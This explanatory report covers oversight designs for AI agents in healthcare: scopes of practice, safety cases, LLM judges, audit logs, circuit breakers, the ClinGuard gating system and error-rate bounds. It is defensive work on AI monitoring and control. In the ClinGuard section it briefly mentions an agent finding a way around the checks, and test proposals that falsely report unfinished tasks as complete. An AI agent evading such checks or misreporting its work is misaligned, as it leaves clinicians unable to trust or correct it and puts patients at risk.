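*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone only on cases that meet defined criteria and having it support a clinician on the rest. The criteria can restrict the drug or test, the dose and the type of patient. For example, an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs might have a maximum dose, a maximum change per step and no permission to treat anyone over 80.

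Liu and Liu would write these limits into an automation scope of practice, a record of what an agent may do and under which conditions. A safety case then explains why the hospital considers the arrangement safe, using evidence from where the agent works, and describes the remaining risks. The table uses invented details to show what the two documents might contain for the woman's repeat potassium test.

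| Document | Entry | Repeat potassium test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of practice | Permitted action | Order one test of potassium and creatinine |
| Scope of practice | Patients | Adults taking a listed heart drug, with stable kidney function and a normal last potassium result |
| Scope of practice | Escalation | Potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, a clear fall in kidney function, or no result within three days of the due date |
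| Scope of practice | Operating conditions | The laboratory's results reach the agent the same day, and a nurse is on duty to receive escalations |
| Safety case | Evidence | 1,000 reviewed cases at this clinic without a serious error |
| Safety case | Remaining risk | The patient may go to a laboratory that doesn't send its results to the clinic |

Permission depends on these conditions. If the laboratory's connection fails, the agent can no longer detect a dangerous result, so the hospital should withdraw its permission or require approval before the action until the connection works again. Liu and Liu's examples show how to classify actions but don't show that delegating them is safe. Liu and Liu also want independent tests of whether different people classify the same action the same way and how much work the documents take.

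The same record could serve clinicians and regulators. Bruce reports that the AMA wants agents' clinical authority to depend on evidence, and a safety case is a natural place for that evidence. Utah's draft would require hospitals to record each AI tool's version, its class and the patients it serves. They would also have to record who may act on the tool's output, when a clinician must review that output, whom to tell when the tool fails, and who is legally responsible for it.

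Software should enforce the limits too. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends giving an agent only the access it needs, so one that orders potassium tests couldn't change the medication list. It makes good sense to restrict what an agent can write to the record, but restricting what it can read can be dangerous if it plans treatment, because it might be unable to open a note relevant to the plan.

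### Samples, logs and automatic suspension

After an agent has acted alone, physicians can check a random sample of its decisions. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate but misses most individual errors. Another AI could help physicians find more of them.

Collaco, Wood and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic had a language model grade 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant (*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, 2026). Physicians had judged 357 of the assistant's responses incorrect. The grading model flagged 322 of these, along with 50 that the physicians considered correct. If physicians had read only the 372 flagged responses, they would have found 90% of the errors, compared with about 29% in a random sample of the same size.

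The judge passed the other 35 errors, so a clinic would still need to review a random sample to find what its judge misses. The judge and the assistant also used the same underlying model, so they could be prone to the same errors. Answers to patients' questions are also probably easier to grade than treatment plans.

Logs let people reconstruct what an agent did. Roberts and Kowalczyk want to extend the usual record of who opened which file so that it covers each step in sequence. This would partly satisfy a nurse interviewed in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, who welcomed the idea of an agent coordinating the next steps but still wanted to know what it had done. A log of 27 tool calls is too long to read for every patient, so staff also need a short summary.

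A hospital also has to be able to stop the agent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises the hospital to decide beforehand what will pause the agent automatically, who can pause and restart it, how staff will work while it is paused, and how often to test the pause mechanism. For potassium tests, the trigger might be a serious injury, a sudden rise in orders, or several unanswered escalations. Staff need a plan because patients may be harmed if their tests stop and nobody takes over.

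### ClinGuard

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, combine many of these controls in software that sits between an agent and the hospital's systems. The agent can only propose an action. Fixed rules, which people write, then check five things:

1. whether the agent has permission for the action;
2. whether each claim has a source;
3. whether the action follows the hospital's policies;
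4. whether the proposal is complete and consistent;
5. how risky the action is, and who is responsible for it.

ClinGuard then approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to a person. High-risk clinical orders stay in draft until a clinician signs them.

Each decision goes into a log. Every entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match and an auditor could notice. The log also records what information the agent had when it proposed the action. If the woman with heart failure sued, this record could help establish that the agent had never retrieved the other hospital's note.

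An agent begins at level 0, where it drafts actions that nobody carries out. At level 1, a person approves each action, and at level 2, the agent may carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks alone. These levels are separate from Liu and Liu's scale. If near misses or delays increase, or results worsen for some patient groups, a circuit breaker automatically lowers the agent's level and sends the remaining work to people. ClinGuard also raises an alarm if it starts approving every proposal, because the agent may have found a way around the checks.

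ClinGuard is a proof of concept with no clinical results. Its worked example is finding nursing facility places for hospital patients, not writing treatment plans. The developers tested it by damaging proposals, for example by removing a required document or reporting an unfinished task as complete. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 damaged proposals based on artificial patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real hospital records.

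These figures may overstate ClinGuard's performance on errors that arise naturally, because the developers designed the faults around its own checks. ClinGuard also approved none of the proposals in the tests, partly because the records lacked forms it required. The results therefore don't show whether it would approve good proposals, which it must do to be useful as well as safe. The team proposes a trial at Duke University in which hospital units would start using ClinGuard at different, randomly chosen times.

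Unlike a physician's attention, fixed rules apply equally to the first plan of the day and the three-hundredth, but they catch only the problems that someone thought to write a rule for. A rule that no patient may start sacubitril/valsartan until someone has recorded whether they have had angioedema would have held the woman's order.

### What error-free cases can prove

Before a clinic lets an agent act alone, it has to decide how many reviewed cases are enough. Suppose physicians check $n$ independent cases and find no serious error. If the agent's true error rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability is only 5%:

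$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if an AI agent makes no serious errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.3% after 1,000. Doctronic's first two stages in Utah cover these numbers of patients. A first stage without a serious error would therefore still be compatible with a rate of 12 serious errors per 1,000 patients. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a clinic would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

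If physicians review 250 treatment plans and find no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is about 1.2%, assuming they would notice every such error. If they would notice only 40% of serious errors, the 250 reviews provide about as much evidence as 100 reviews that would catch them all, and the bound rises to about 3%. A clinic could estimate this percentage by planting errors in some plans and counting how many the physicians notice.

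Cases are often less independent than they look. Suppose 10 of the 250 patients have a dangerous drug reaction recorded only at another hospital. Even if the agent made no mistakes with these 10, the upper bound on its error rate for such patients would be about 26%. If none of the 250 had such a reaction, the agent could have a perfect record and still miss every one in later patients. A separate threshold for each drug class, as in Dinsmore's account of the pilot, would reduce this problem across drug classes but not across types of patient.

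A bound also applies only to the version of the agent that the clinic tested. Agweyu and colleagues describe their own results as tied to a particular model, and ClinGuard recalculates its normal range whenever the model changes. Strictly, the count must restart at zero with a new model, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one never made. A clinic could save some work by running the new version on stored cases and having physicians examine each decision that differs from the old version's, but the stored cases may not include the kind of patient for whom the new version makes mistakes.

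A new patient population weakens the bound for a similar reason. An agent with 1,000 clean cases at a city hospital, where most records are in one system, might do much worse at a rural clinic where patients' records are spread across three systems. The agent should start again with prior approval at the rural clinic, though the earlier results might justify a shorter first stage.

### The heart failure plan under a combined design

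A clinic could combine most of these designs, with the strictest controls on the most dangerous decisions. For the woman with heart failure, this might work as follows.

1. **Clinic leaders and cardiologists** set the limits in advance. The agent may order repeat potassium tests alone, but a physician must approve every new heart drug. Before anyone starts sacubitril/valsartan, an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, someone must ask the patient about past swelling of the face, lips or tongue.
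2. **The agent** searches the clinic's records, the pharmacy list and every outside system it can reach. Ordinary software compares the search log with the required list and marks what is missing.
3. **The agent** messages the woman to ask where else she has had treatment and whether a medicine has ever made her swell. If she doesn't reply within a day, **a nurse** calls. She mentions the tablet that made her tongue swell.
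4. **The agent** stops, because her answer conflicts with "no known drug allergies", and escalates the case. **The nurse** gets the old note from the other hospital and corrects the allergy list.
5. **The cardiologist** reads the summary and the note, speaks to the woman and writes down a provisional treatment before opening the agent's revised plan. Both rule out sacubitril/valsartan and ACE inhibitors. The cardiologist decides to try an ARB cautiously, explains what to do if the swelling returns and signs the order.
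6. **The agent** orders the potassium test two weeks later without further approval, because ARBs can raise potassium too. It files a normal result and escalates a high one to **the physician on duty**.
7. **Physicians** review a random sample of the delegated tests each month, along with any that an AI judge flags. Software suspends the agent's permission if it crosses one of the agreed limits.

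The design relies mostly on the question to the woman. If she had forgotten the reaction and the other hospital never answered, the cardiologist would still know that nobody had seen that hospital's records, and could wait or choose a less risky drug. The design makes the mistake less likely but can't guarantee that someone finds the note.

The design also takes physicians' time. Suppose that 60 of the clinic's 300 weekly plans start a risky drug, and that physicians review each of these for eight minutes. The other 240 contain only delegated actions, and physicians sample 24 of them for five minutes each. Review would then take ten hours a week, compared with five hours for one-minute checks of every plan and 25 hours for five-minute checks. Nurses' calls and writing the rules would take additional time.

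### Demands that the designs don't meet

Giving physicians better information may increase their legal risk. Nonalgorithmic explains that under Utah's draft, a clinician who acts on a wrong output is presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A cardiologist who ignored a clear notice that the agent had not searched other hospitals might lose this protection. That seems fair, but it gives physicians a reason to dislike a design that helps their patients.

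Under the draft, AI could also act before a clinician's review only if the state had signed a temporary agreement allowing it, and that agreement could not waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls the system, which might include a hospital that configures it, could be sued as a healthcare provider. Hospitals may find it harder to get the information they need to judge these risks from their vendors, because from 28 December a federal rule will stop requiring certified record systems to disclose how predictive tools were built and how well they perform.

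The table compares the designs with the main demands of regulators and clinicians.

| Demand | Who makes it | Designs that address it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians can review the basis for the advice | FDA | Source links, list of missing records | Partly met: a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its advice |
| A person can override and stop the system | EU AI Act | Prior approval, escalation, automatic suspension | Met, if the hospital tests the switch and someone is on duty |
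| A clinician properly reviews each output before it reaches the patient | Utah's draft law | Protected time, physician's own view first | Met for approved drugs; **unmet** for delegated actions, which would need a state agreement |
| A licensed professional authorises prescriptions | Most US states, UK | Physician signs each new drug order | Met for new drugs; **unmet** if the agent prescribes alone |
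| The maker shows that an agent acting alone is safe enough to sell | FDA | Safety case, testing on live cases without acting | **Unmet**: the FDA has not said what evidence it would accept |
| The treating physician directs the agent | AMA | Limits set by physicians, prior approval for risky steps | Probably met, though the AMA could want more involvement in delegated actions |
| The agent earns its authority through evidence | AMA | Planted errors, sampling, rule of three | Partly met: these measure errors, but trials have **not shown** better outcomes for patients |
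| Staff know what the agent has done | Clinicians in interviews | Step-by-step log, short summary | Met, if the summary is accurate |
| Physicians have enough time to review | Toro-Tobon and other critics | Limit on plans per hour, delegation of low-risk actions | **Unmet** unless the employer pays for the time |
| Developers and hospitals share liability | AMA | Log, scope-of-practice record | **Unmet**: records help to show who was at fault, but laws and contracts decide who pays |
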